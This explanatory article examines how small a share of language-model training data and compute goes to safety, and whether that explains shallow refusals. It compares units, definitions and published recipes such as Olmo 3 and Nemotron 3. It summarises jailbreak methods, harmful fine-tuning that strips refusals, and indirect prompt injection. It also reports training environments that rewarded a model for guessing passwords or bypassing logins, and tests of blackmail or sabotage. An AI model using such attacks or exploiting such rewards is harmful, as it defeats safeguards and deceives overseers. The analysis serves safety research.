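# The small share of training compute and data spent on safety, and whether it explains shallow safety training

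## How safety is trained into language models, and the claim that there is too little of it

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. By far the longest stage teaches it to imitate an enormous body of text, both good and bad. Shorter stages at the end turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Safety training is the part of training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Most of it comes late, and there is very little of it compared with the training that comes before.

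Safety training is also easy to undo. A small amount of further training can remove a finished model's refusals, and a well-chosen prompt can often get around them with no training at all. One explanation is that models train on too few examples of refusing, compared with trillions of tokens of other text, for the behavior to become robust. If so, developers could make models more robustly safe by devoting more data and compute to safety training. Otherwise, adding more of the same data would mostly be wasted effort.

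### From raw text to an assistant

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every training stage. This account follows *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

Language models are first pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, many of them from crawled web text and academic papers. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Training lowers this loss, which makes the model better at predicting its corpus. The loss does not distinguish desirable continuations from undesirable ones.

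Mid-training keeps the same next-token objective but changes the data. For Olmo 3, it uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, math and general knowledge, deliberately including some instructions and worked reasoning. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, train the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little training as an assistant.

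Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. The loss has the same form as before, but the model now learns to imitate these responses. Some examples demonstrate refusal by pairing a harmful request with a response that declines it. The smaller of Olmo 3's two reasoning models trained on 2.27 million SFT examples, of which about 90,000 came from safety datasets.

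In preference tuning, the developer supplies two responses to each prompt and marks one as better, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. Olmo 3's preference tuning used 200,000 such prompts, about 11,900 of them from safety sets. It is unclear how much the safety prompts taught the model about refusing, because the developers took the "better" response from a large model and the "worse" one from a much smaller model, regardless of whether either response refused. They were aiming for a gap in reasoning quality.

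In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses rather than copying example answers. A scorer rates each response, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a program that checks a math result, another language model applying a rubric, or a reward model fitted to human judgments. Meta used reward modeling, with safety data, for its Llama 2 chat models. Olmo 3's roughly 100,000 RL prompts cover math, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

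Models usually learn to refuse during post-training, through demonstrations and comparisons and sometimes through a safety reward in RL. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as still the dominant practice, but they also note newer attempts to introduce safety material at earlier stages, including their own.

### What it means for safety to be deep

Safety depth is how much later training or adversarial prompting it takes to undo a model's safe behavior, and safety is shallow if it takes little. Researchers usually measure it with the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) computed this rate by giving a model 330 harmful instructions and having GPT-4 judge the answers. They called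 the result an ASR only when the test involved an attack, and a "harmfulness rate" otherwise. Some other researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, don't make this distinction.

Safety training appeared completely effective in those 2024 tests when no one attacked the model. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the safety-trained chat version never did. The depth of safety training refers to what it takes to make the chat version give harmful answers, and researchers test this in three ways.

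One way to get around safety training is to change the prompt and leave the model's weights alone. Attackers put the request inside a role-play, use automated search to find a string of characters that makes the model comply, or, where the interface allows, write the opening words of the model's answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, tested 56 such techniques on 32 open models.

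Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead. The tester trains the finished model further on harmful examples and counts how many examples or training steps it takes before the model stops refusing. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised the share of test instructions that received the most harmful grade of answer from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%.

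Both models are now long out of date, but newer models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models whose weights anyone can download, including five variants that other researchers had hardened. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but preliminary runs at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. According to a review they cite, inventors of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

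Large step counts should be interpreted with care. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Their developers had filtered such material out of the pretraining data, so the result shows resistance to acquiring missing knowledge, which is a different property from firmly refusing to reveal knowledge a model already has.

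The remaining test is whether safe behavior survives ordinary later training with no attacker involved, such as when a business adapts a model to its own work. In the 2023 experiments, one pass over Alpaca, a popular and harmless instruction dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Zhao and colleagues study the same problem under the name "general-only training", meaning later SFT or RL with no safety data or safety reward. Such erosion is common but not inevitable. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model's score on its developers' safety tests rose from 67.7 to 70.7 over an RL stage that had no safety category.

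### Why the tests can disagree

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, because a prompt can only draw on behaviors the model already has, while fine-tuning can remove them. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety verdicts between passages of the pretraining text, so that their model learned to check its own output as it generated it. The model resisted adversarial prompts better than either of the two models they compared it with. When the provider controlled the fine-tuning, mixed a few of the original training examples into the customer's data and cued the self-check at inference time, the attack success rate was 0% after benign fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who had downloaded the model could skip both precautions, and without them the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%, respectively.

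A defense that limits the harm from benign fine-tuning may not protect against malicious tampering, even though both change the model's weights. In TamperBench, one of the hardened Llama models averaged 0.26 for harmfulness after benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended original, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering.

A broken model can also look safe in testing. Another hardened variant cut the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but before any tampering it scored about 0.18 on the general-ability test, compared with about 0.45 for the original model. Part of its apparent resistance may have been an inability to give a useful answer to anything. For all these reasons, a claim that a method makes safety "deeper" means little unless we know which test the method passed.

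### The argument from quantity

Written out, the claim that there is too little safety training has three steps:

1. Safety training is a tiny share of all training.
2. How firmly a model holds a behavior depends on the share of training behind it.
3. So safety is shallow, and a larger share would deepen it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come close to the first two steps in *Alignment Pretraining*. They observe that pretraining accounts for most of a modern model's compute and data, so tendencies acquired there may be hard to overwrite. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the most explicit version of the argument in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They derive a result in which later training disturbs a model's fit to a dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, and they call the resulting tendency to slip back toward pretraining behavior "elasticity".

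Of the three claims, the one that the share is tiny seems least likely to be wrong. If each of Olmo 3's 90,000 safety examples ran to 2,000 tokens (a guess, for scale only), together they would equal about 0.003% of the pretraining tokens. The share might be much larger under a broader definition of safety training, if measured in compute instead of tokens, or in a leading developer's private recipe. Announced budgets don't settle the question, because compute for alignment research need not go into training any released model to refuse. This applies to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing resources to alignment, which Qi and colleagues noted at the time.

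The claim that safety training holds more firmly when it makes up a larger share of training is more open to challenge. A small amount of training that overrides a large amount would be evidence against it, and Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They mid-trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit cut that to 13%. The much larger volume of earlier training did not prevent this change, although the setting is artificial and unrelated to refusals, and the small dose had the advantage of coming last.

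The ten-example result from 2023 can't settle whether the quantity argument is right, because it fits the argument about as well as it counts against it. Ten harmful examples overcame thousands or millions of safety examples, which suggests that quantity isn't what matters. But if models are elastic, the ten examples only had to weaken the safety training, and the far larger amount of pretraining could then pull the model back toward its earlier behavior.

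One could test the conclusion that a larger share would deepen safety by varying the amount of safety data, holding everything else fixed, and measuring how much safety survives later training. The findings so far conflict. *LoX* (2025), a paper on hardening models against fine-tuning, reports an attack success rate (ASR) after later fine-tuning of 33% for a model aligned on 22,500 examples and 15% for one aligned on 65,600. Ji and colleagues saw the reverse when the later training was harmful: models that had received more safe examples, up to 10,000, started out safer but lost safety faster and ended up less safe. This result is awkward for the argument because the same paper gives the firmness premise its most formal support. It does not necessarily refute the argument, since 1,000 and 10,000 examples are both negligible beside trillions of tokens. But if the share has to grow by several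 orders of magnitude before it helps, nobody could add enough safety data within post-training as it now exists.

Other explanations are that the objective rewards nothing beyond the refusal itself, that training changes little except the first few tokens of an answer, or that safety is introduced too late. Qi, Panda and colleagues hold the second view, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical derivation for it. In support of the third, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites recent studies in which models with safety built into pretraining kept it better under later fine-tuning than models given safety training only in post-training. The effects of timing and amount are hard to separate, however, because a developer who moves safety to an earlier stage tends to add much more of it at the same time. Tice and colleagues, for example, added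 about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI before post-training, more than the roughly 4 billion in their whole SFT stage.

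## What counts as safety training, and how to measure its share

The rough figure of 0.003% for Olmo 3 is only one way to state its safety share, which depends on the unit of measurement, which training counts as safety, and the total used for comparison. For one hypothetical model, the share ranges from 0.0017% to about 2.5% across these choices.

### Examples, tokens and updates

Examples are the easiest unit to count, but the number in a dataset may differ from the number processed during training. The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes fine-tuning one of the company's open models for many epochs (complete passes) on small datasets and only a few on large ones. Training on 10,000 safety examples five times gives a model as many exposures as training on 50,000 once, but with less variety.

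Examples also vary in length. Nemotron 3 Nano trained on over 18 million SFT samples, which averaged roughly 12,000 tokens each, judging by its batch settings. If 1% of those samples were 200-token refusals, they would make up only about 0.02% of the tokens.

The safety share also depends on whether the count includes every token the model reads or only those it learns to write. In SFT, developers usually compute the loss only on the response. For example, a 1,000-token jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) with a 50-token refusal adds 1,050 tokens of processing but only 50 that carry loss. In pretraining, nearly every token carries loss, so counting only tokens that carry loss makes the safety share smaller.

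Even tokens that carry loss can have unequal weight. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two stages of SFT for a larger model. In the first, NVIDIA averaged the loss over all output tokens in a batch. In the second, it averaged within each conversation and then across conversations. Suppose a batch consists of a 50-token refusal and a 4,950-token math solution. The refusal gets 1% of the weight under the first method and 50% under the second. NVIDIA changed methods because long outputs were dominating the loss and the model had become worse at giving short answers to long inputs. Refusals are usually short too, so the change would tend to give them more weight, although it wasn't made for safety.

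A similar dilution may occur when a model learns to reason before answering. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess puzzles. With the same number of updates, models that learned from reasoning traces followed by the solution did worse on their first attempt than models that learned from the solution alone. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the solution made up a smaller share of the loss.

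An optimizer update is one change to the model's weights, computed from a whole batch. Nemotron 3 Nano's SFT took 13,000 updates, each using about 1,400 samples. If 1% of the samples concerned safety, an average update would include about 14 of them. Safety's share could then be counted as nearly all of the updates or as 1% of the samples used in them. Updates also vary in size, partly because developers change the learning rate between stages.

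### Counting compute

Compute puts all the stages on one scale. Running a model forward over a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). For D tokens and N active parameters, that gives two approximations:

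- Training on the tokens costs about 6ND FLOP.
- Generating the tokens costs about 2ND FLOP.

"Active" matters because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. Nemotron 3 Super has 120.6 billion parameters but uses only 12.7 billion per token, so using the full number in the formula would overstate its compute more than ninefold. The approximations also leave out the part of the compute per token that grows with the length of the text.

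SFT takes 6N FLOPs per token. RL takes 8N because the model must generate each token before training on it. Many RL runs also use a reference model, a frozen copy that processes each response so that training can penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point. This adds another 2N. Shen and colleagues use both totals, 8N without a reference model and 10N with one. *sGPO* (2026) also starts from 10N but gives an effective total of about 12N including overhead.

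These totals assume that the model trains once on everything it generates, and often it doesn't. A common RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. If all of them get the same score, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, and the developer can drop the group. The fuller formula therefore counts generated and trained tokens separately:

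compute ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

Safety prompts can easily waste compute. If a model already refuses a request 16 times out of 16, it learns nothing from that group of responses, but generating them still uses compute. The baseline run in *Divergent Paths* (2026) dropped such groups, and generation took 89% of its compute while training took only 11%. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA reduced this waste before RL began by removing prompts that the model consistently got right.

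Long prompts complicate the count further. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) points out that the model processes a prompt once before generating, but processes it again in training for every sampled response. If the model samples 16 responses to a long jailbreak prompt, it therefore processes that prompt 16 times in training.

The number of prompts or responses can be a poor measure of compute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that tries random changes to the weights and never computes a gradient. The gradient-free method sampled 90,000 responses per run, while GRPO sampled 19,200. GRPO still used 1.2 to 1.3 times as much compute, because it used five times as much per token and its responses were longer.

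That comparison leaves out the compute used by the judge, the model that scores the responses, which can be a serious omission. In one stage of Nemotron 3 Nano's training, the judge had 22 billion active parameters and the model in training had about 3.6 billion. Each token the judge read required about 44 billion FLOP, more than the 36 billion needed to generate a token and train on it, even when a reference model is included. The judge had fewer tokens to process, though, because it read only the final answers and not the reasoning before them.

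Making the data also takes compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) includes the compute used for rejection sampling, in which a model generates answers until one is acceptable. If that takes R attempts of D tokens each, sampling uses 2RND FLOPs, even though only one attempt enters the dataset. Developers who filter safety responses in the same way use more compute than the size of the finished dataset suggests.

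The best unit depends on the question. Compute measures how much of a developer's resources were used, but much of it goes to generating text, which changes no weights. The number of tokens that carry loss more closely measures how much the model was trained to refuse. It also fits Ji and colleagues' elasticity argument better, because that argument concerns dataset sizes.

No unit for measuring safety training accounts for its quality. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models would use blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas helped as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. By token count, the second dataset contained about 28 times as much safety training.

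### Narrow, middle and wide definitions

The narrow definition covers only harmful prompts paired with safe responses. It most closely matches what an attack success rate measures, though a safe response need not be a refusal. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA sorted prompts by the kind of response they called for, such as refusing with a short explanation, offering a helpline, or answering only the harmless part of a request.

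The middle definition adds preference pairs about safety, safety rewards in RL, and contrast data to reduce over-refusal. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, because it resembles a harmful one. Contrast data are examples of the model answering such harmless requests. NVIDIA included contrast data in the SFT data for Nemotron 3 Super. It also built two RL environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) for safety, one to reduce over-refusal and one to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

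It is debatable whether contrast data belong in the count. A model could pass every test of harmful requests by refusing everything, so it needs examples of both requests to refuse and requests to answer to learn the difference. But each contrast example rewards the model for complying. A developer could double the middle share by adding contrast data without making refusals firmer, and might even weaken them.

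The wide definition includes all training toward a written specification of conduct, covering things like honesty and staying within instructions. OpenAI publishes such a document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its contents, which include firm limits that users cannot override, defaults for truthfulness, writing style and quality of work, and guidance on avoiding irreversible side effects. In one example, OpenAI wants the model to help a user with a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification. Training a model to write that plan would be safety training under the wide definition.

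Ordinary training can also teach behavior that a specification calls for. The Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work on difficult calculations, but OpenAI reports that its current models learn to do so naturally through RL. It is hard to say how much of that RL should count as training toward the specification.

A stricter version of the wide definition would count only training whose main purpose is to shape conduct. Kutasov and colleagues describe several kinds: documents that discuss Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants its models to have), stories about AIs behaving well (one set has 14 million tokens), and the advice conversations about ethical dilemmas. Most of this material falls outside the narrow definition because it doesn't pair a harmful request with a safe response.

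### When one update serves several goals

Some training has no clear label even after the unit and definition are settled. In the main RL stage for Nemotron 3 Super, each update used 256 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt, drawn from 21 environments, two of which were for safety. Safety's share of the training isn't necessarily 2/21, because environments can contribute different numbers of prompts and responses of different lengths. NVIDIA mixed the environments because training on one at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks.

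If each response belongs to one environment, anyone with the training logs can add up the safety tokens, but this is impossible when one response earns two kinds of reward. Suppose a coding agent gains reward for fixing a bug and loses some for disabling a security check. The same tokens then train both coding skill and restraint. One could count the whole response as safety training, count none of it, or split it in proportion to the reward weights. But the weights don't measure how much the model learned from each reward. If all 16 responses leave the security check on, the safety reward is the same for each and cancels out under GRPO, whatever its weight.

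Reward models also make safety's share of training harder to measure. Nemotron 3 Nano's RL environments with checkable answers covered math, coding and tool use, among other areas, but none were for safety. A separate RL stage used a reward model that NVIDIA trained partly on safety data. Counting environments would put the safety share of this RL at zero, even though the reward model may have favored safer answers.

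In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic describes all of post-training as aimed at producing an assistant whose behavior fits the values in its constitution. Taken literally, that makes all of post-training, including practice at coding, safety training in the wide sense. Within RL, however, Anthropic distinguishes environments for capabilities from those for alignment and for being "helpful, honest, and harmless".

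Some of the capability training worked against the constitution's aims. A small fraction of the tasks gave the model a login screen but no password, and attempts earned more reward if they guessed common passwords or got around the login. Anthropic later found that about half of its computer-use environments either encouraged hacking or left openings for it, and it removed those environments from future runs. This training adds to the safety share if the wide definition goes by the developer's intentions, but should reduce it if the definition goes by the effects.

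Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards. A developer with such a version could define safety training as the training that only the released model received. That would give a usable measure of the parts of training that a developer can leave out, but it wouldn't divide up rewards that serve both safety and helpfulness.

### One model, four shares

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 32 billion active parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

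The model's safety SFT uses 200,000 harmful prompts with safe responses, averaging 500 tokens per example. One pass covers 100 million tokens and takes 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.0017% of pretraining compute.

Safety RL uses 10,000 prompts with 16 responses of 2,000 tokens each, or 320 million tokens, not counting the prompts. At 8N FLOP per token, this takes 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.007% of pretraining compute. Adding a reference model would raise the share to about 0.009%. The RL prompts make up less than 5% of the safety examples but account for about 81% of the safety compute (without a reference model).

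For the wide definition, suppose the developer also trains on 2 billion tokens of documents about good conduct, then runs RL for honesty and following instructions on 200,000 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and 4,000 tokens per response. The widest count also includes 100 billion tokens of RL on coding and other tasks, on the grounds that competent work is part of the specification. The compute for all the RL in the table is 8N per token.

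| Definition | Training included | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow | Safety SFT | 0.1 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0017% |
| Middle | Also safety RL | 0.42 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.0088% |
| Wide, conduct only | Also documents and RL about conduct | 15.2 billion | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 0.33% |
| Wide, all post-training | Also RL on other tasks | 115.2 billion | 2.9 × 10²² | 2.5% |

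The conduct-only share is about 200 times the narrow share, and the widest share is about 1,500 times the narrow share. Nothing added after the middle row has to include a harmful request, so a developer could report a much larger safety share without giving the model any more practice at refusing.

The measured share also depends on which total is used. This model's safety SFT and safety RL together equal 0.0088% of its pretraining compute but make up 0.34% of its post-training compute, a figure about 40 times as large.

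## Safety examples in published training recipes

The safety share is easiest to compare for SFT, because developers who describe their training in detail usually give the number of SFT examples. Safety makes up between 0.015% and about 12% of SFT examples in the recipes that give enough detail to calculate the share.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports using only 27,540 SFT examples. Meta collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations before relying on RL for safety, so the share may have been around a tenth. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta made its safety data but gives no count. The Allen Institute for AI provided the first full accounting when it released all the data for *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). Three safety datasets supplied 110,983 of its 939,344 SFT examples, and leaving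 them out had little effect on the model's other skills.

Ettinger and colleagues later trained Olmo 3 at the same institute. Most of the other recent figures come from NVIDIA. Besides Nemotron 3 Nano and Super, the company has described a larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for mathematics and programming contests that a separate NVIDIA team built on Nano's base model.

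| Model | Date | SFT examples | Safety examples | Safety share of SFT | Safety in preference tuning | Safety in RL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 27,540 | A few thousand | Perhaps 10% | No separate stage | Yes, through a safety reward model |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Yes, amount not published | No RL stage |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | 939,344 | 110,983 | 11.8% | Not counted separately | None |
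| Olmo 3 Think 7B | November 2025 | 2.27 million | About 90,000 | 4.0% | 11,900 of 200,000 prompts (6%) | No safety category |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | Over 18 million | At least 4,000 | Unknown | No separate stage | In one stage |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | Over 7 million | 45,000 | About 0.6% | No separate stage | 2 of 21 environments |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | About 26.6 million | 4,000 | 0.015% | No separate stage | In one or two stages |
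| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Over 9 million | 135,000 | At most about 1.5% | No separate stage | Yes, share not given |

These counts fit the middle definition of safety training better than the narrow one. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 drew on datasets that mix harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, and NVIDIA balanced Nano's unsafe prompts with safe ones. The number of examples that demonstrate a refusal is therefore smaller than the counts in the table.

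The safety count for NVIDIA's Nano is a minimum, because Yang and colleagues took their 4,000 safety samples from Nano's data and may have left some out. Ultra's total of 9 million is the sum of the datasets whose sizes NVIDIA gives: 3.7 million samples for math, 3.5 million for competitive programming, 1.2 million for chip design, about 490,000 for smaller categories and 135,000 for safety. Any other datasets would raise the total and lower safety's 1.5% share, which also assumes that NVIDIA used each listed dataset once and in full.

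### Nemotron-Cascade 2 in full

Yang and colleagues give a size for every category of their SFT data, which makes theirs the easiest large recipe to check.

| Category | Samples (thousands) |
|---|---:|
| General chat | 10,572 |
| Competition math | 4,376 |
| Competitive programming | 4,200 |
| Science | 2,700 |
| Scientific coding | 1,100 |
| Conversational tool use | 822 |
| Mathematical proofs | 816 |
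| Instruction following | 791 |
| Software engineering | 514 |
| Terminal use | 490 |
| Long documents | 234 |
| Safety | 4 |
| **Total** | **26,619** |

Safety accounts for 4,000 of about 26.6 million samples, or 0.015%. The next-smallest category, long documents, is nearly 60 times as large.

The total is slightly uncertain because Yang and colleagues report 372,000 chat samples without reasoning, but the two parts they describe add up to 630,000. Using the larger number raises the total to about 26.9 million and barely changes the share. Rounding in the safety count matters more, since "4K" could mean anything from 3,500 to 4,500, which puts the share between 0.013% and 0.017%. Training made about one and a half passes over the data, so the model was trained on roughly 6,000 safety examples out of 40 million, counting repeats.

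Other categories probably contain some refusals too. The chat data include 4.6 million samples with prompts from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. Some people ask chatbots for harmful things, and the models that wrote the responses had also had safety training. If one in a thousand of those samples contained a refusal, that would be 4,600 refusals, more than in the whole safety category. Nobody has published the actual number. The 0.015% figure covers only deliberate safety data, so it may understate how often the model saw a refusal.

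The same problem affects the other recipes, but it matters most for this one because it has so few deliberate safety examples. A few thousand stray refusals could double its safety share but would hardly change Tülu 3's.

After SFT, the model went through a series of RL stages, each for a different kind of task. The reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) stage drew its prompts from two general preference datasets and a "synthetic safety blend" of unstated size. It ran for about 30 steps with 128 prompts each, or about 3,840 prompts, only some of which were for safety. An earlier stage drew partly on the same pool and may also have included safety prompts.

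By comparison, the first RL stage, which trained the model to follow precise instructions, used about 23,000 prompts. The stages with published step counts used roughly 50,000 prompts in total. Even if every RLHF prompt had concerned safety, those prompts would have made up less than 8% of that total.

The model then went through RL on long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. Yang and colleagues describe no safety data in any of these final three stages. They argue that training on one domain at a time rarely damages what a model learned earlier, and their evidence is benchmark scores for math, coding, general knowledge, chat and tool use. Their main results include no test of harmful requests, so it's unclear what the 4,000 examples achieved or how much of their effect survived the later training.

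### How a developer ends up with so few

NVIDIA's account of Nemotron 3 Nano suggests one possible reason why safety makes up a small share of training data. The company decided how much of each dataset to include by estimating how much it needed for the best performance on that task alone. More math or coding data may keep raising scores for a long time. Refusing plainly harmful requests is much easier to learn, and a model can score almost perfectly on an ordinary safety test long before its refusals can withstand fine-tuning. A developer following this rule would stop adding safety data once the model reached that score.

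This is a guess, because NVIDIA doesn't explain how it applied the rule to safety. If it's correct, a small safety share reflects what developers measure more than how much they care about safety. If they measured how many steps of harmful fine-tuning a model withstood, they might follow the same rule and use far more data, or find that more data doesn't help.

The share of safety data also depends on the model's purpose. The same company released Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2 in the same month, and Super's safety share was about 40 times as large. The Cascade team reused some of Super's software engineering data but took its safety samples from the older Nano. The team aimed to reach the top level in mathematics and programming contests with a small model, and training on refusals does not help with that.

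### Nemotron 3 Super's response policies

For Nano, NVIDIA made safe responses by adding instructions to unsafe prompts. A prompt about self-harm, for example, came with a template encouraging the model to mention a suicide prevention helpline. A classifier then filtered the responses. For Super, NVIDIA kept Nano's prompt sources but replaced this method with what it calls a response policy framework.

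The framework first classifies each prompt by the kind of response it should get, such as a refusal or a helpline referral. It uses the prompt's source information, its labeled safety category, and several small classifiers that check for signs such as a risk of self-harm, the targeting of a demographic group, or hostile instructions hidden in the text.

A language model then writes the training example in two steps. It first writes a short reasoning trace about why the request may be unsafe and what limits apply to the answer. It then uses that trace to write the final response, following the chosen policy without citing safety rules more than necessary. A moderation classifier then removes responses it flags as unsafe. NVIDIA based the two-step method on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety guidelines before they answer.

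An example with reasoning gives the model the rule behind the response, which it would have to infer from a plain refusal. The reasoning also makes examples longer, so Super's safety data may be a larger fraction of its tokens than a set of plain refusals would be. But a prompt that the classifiers put in the wrong class will get the wrong kind of response, and the last filter catches only unsafe answers, so a needless refusal would pass through.

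Besides the contrast data on over-refusal, NVIDIA added prompts that test for demographic bias and prompts that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. It also expanded the jailbreaks to cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read.

The 45,000 safety examples are a small part of Super's SFT data. NVIDIA used 96,500 examples to teach the model to write database queries, 366,243 to answer questions about company finances, and 1.5 million to use software tools in general. Examples that teach the model to reason briefly on easy problems make up 2% of the data, about three times the share for safety.

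Ultra kept the same 45,000 examples and added translations into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. NVIDIA translated each one back into English and dropped those that differed too much from the original, about 10–15% per language. It then sampled around 15,000 from each language, which tripled the safety set to 135,000 examples without adding any new requests. The translations may help a model refuse in languages where it had little safety training, but they add much less variety than 90,000 new prompts would.

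### Safety data in reinforcement learning

NVIDIA says the safety data for Nano's reward model consisted of pairs of responses, one better and one worse. For harmful prompts, the better response was safe and the worse one was unsafe. NVIDIA obtained the unsafe responses by using jailbreak templates or by prompting models directly and keeping the harmful outputs. For harmless prompts, the better response was helpful and the worse one was a refusal. Five open models generated the responses, and NVIDIA picked one pair per prompt at random.

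This taught the reward model to penalize both kinds of mistake. NVIDIA then ran RLHF on the same prompts used to train the reward model, so Nano's RL included safety prompts, though the number isn't public. A later round of RL covered math, coding and similar tasks and had no safety environment.

Super's main RL stage included safety tasks. NVIDIA found difficult jailbreaks by running an automated attack on an early version of the model trained only with SFT. The attack rewrote each prompt repeatedly, and NVIDIA kept the versions that succeeded most often. These prompts targeted weaknesses that remained after SFT, so each was more useful for training than a request the model already refused. RLHF came last, after the software engineering stage, and used a reward model that followed written principles on topics including safety. Super's training therefore ended with a stage that could reinforce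 its safe behavior, while Cascade 2's ended with coding.

As developers add more kinds of tasks to RL, each kind gets a smaller part of every update. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes this as diluting the learning signal for each domain. To address this, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers. The main model then writes its own responses, and training moves the probability it gives each token toward the probability given by the teacher for that domain. This method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, gives feedback on every token instead of one score for a whole response.

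The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model that learned from several teachers, including one specifically for alignment and safety. Safety examples made up 1.6% of that teacher's SFT data and a fixed 5% of its RL mixture. The tasks included single requests, long conversations, jailbreaks and tool use, with both harmful and harmless prompts. Both percentages apply only to that teacher, not to the whole model.

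Beam's results show why developers may hesitate to raise the share. More safety training made the teacher more cautious in general, and the developers had to recover the lost helpfulness through distillation. During RL, the teacher's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% from its level after SFT, but its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Over both stages, refusals of harmful requests rose by about 4% and answers to harmless ones fell by roughly 1%.

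### Has the share fallen?

The share of safety examples in the Allen Institute's training data fell from 11.8% for Tülu 3 to 4.0% for Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model a year later. The number of safety examples fell by about a fifth, from 111,000 to 90,000, while the total number of examples more than doubled. If the institute had kept all 111,000, the share would still have fallen to about 4.9%. Most of the decline therefore came from adding other data, much of it for math, coding and reasoning.

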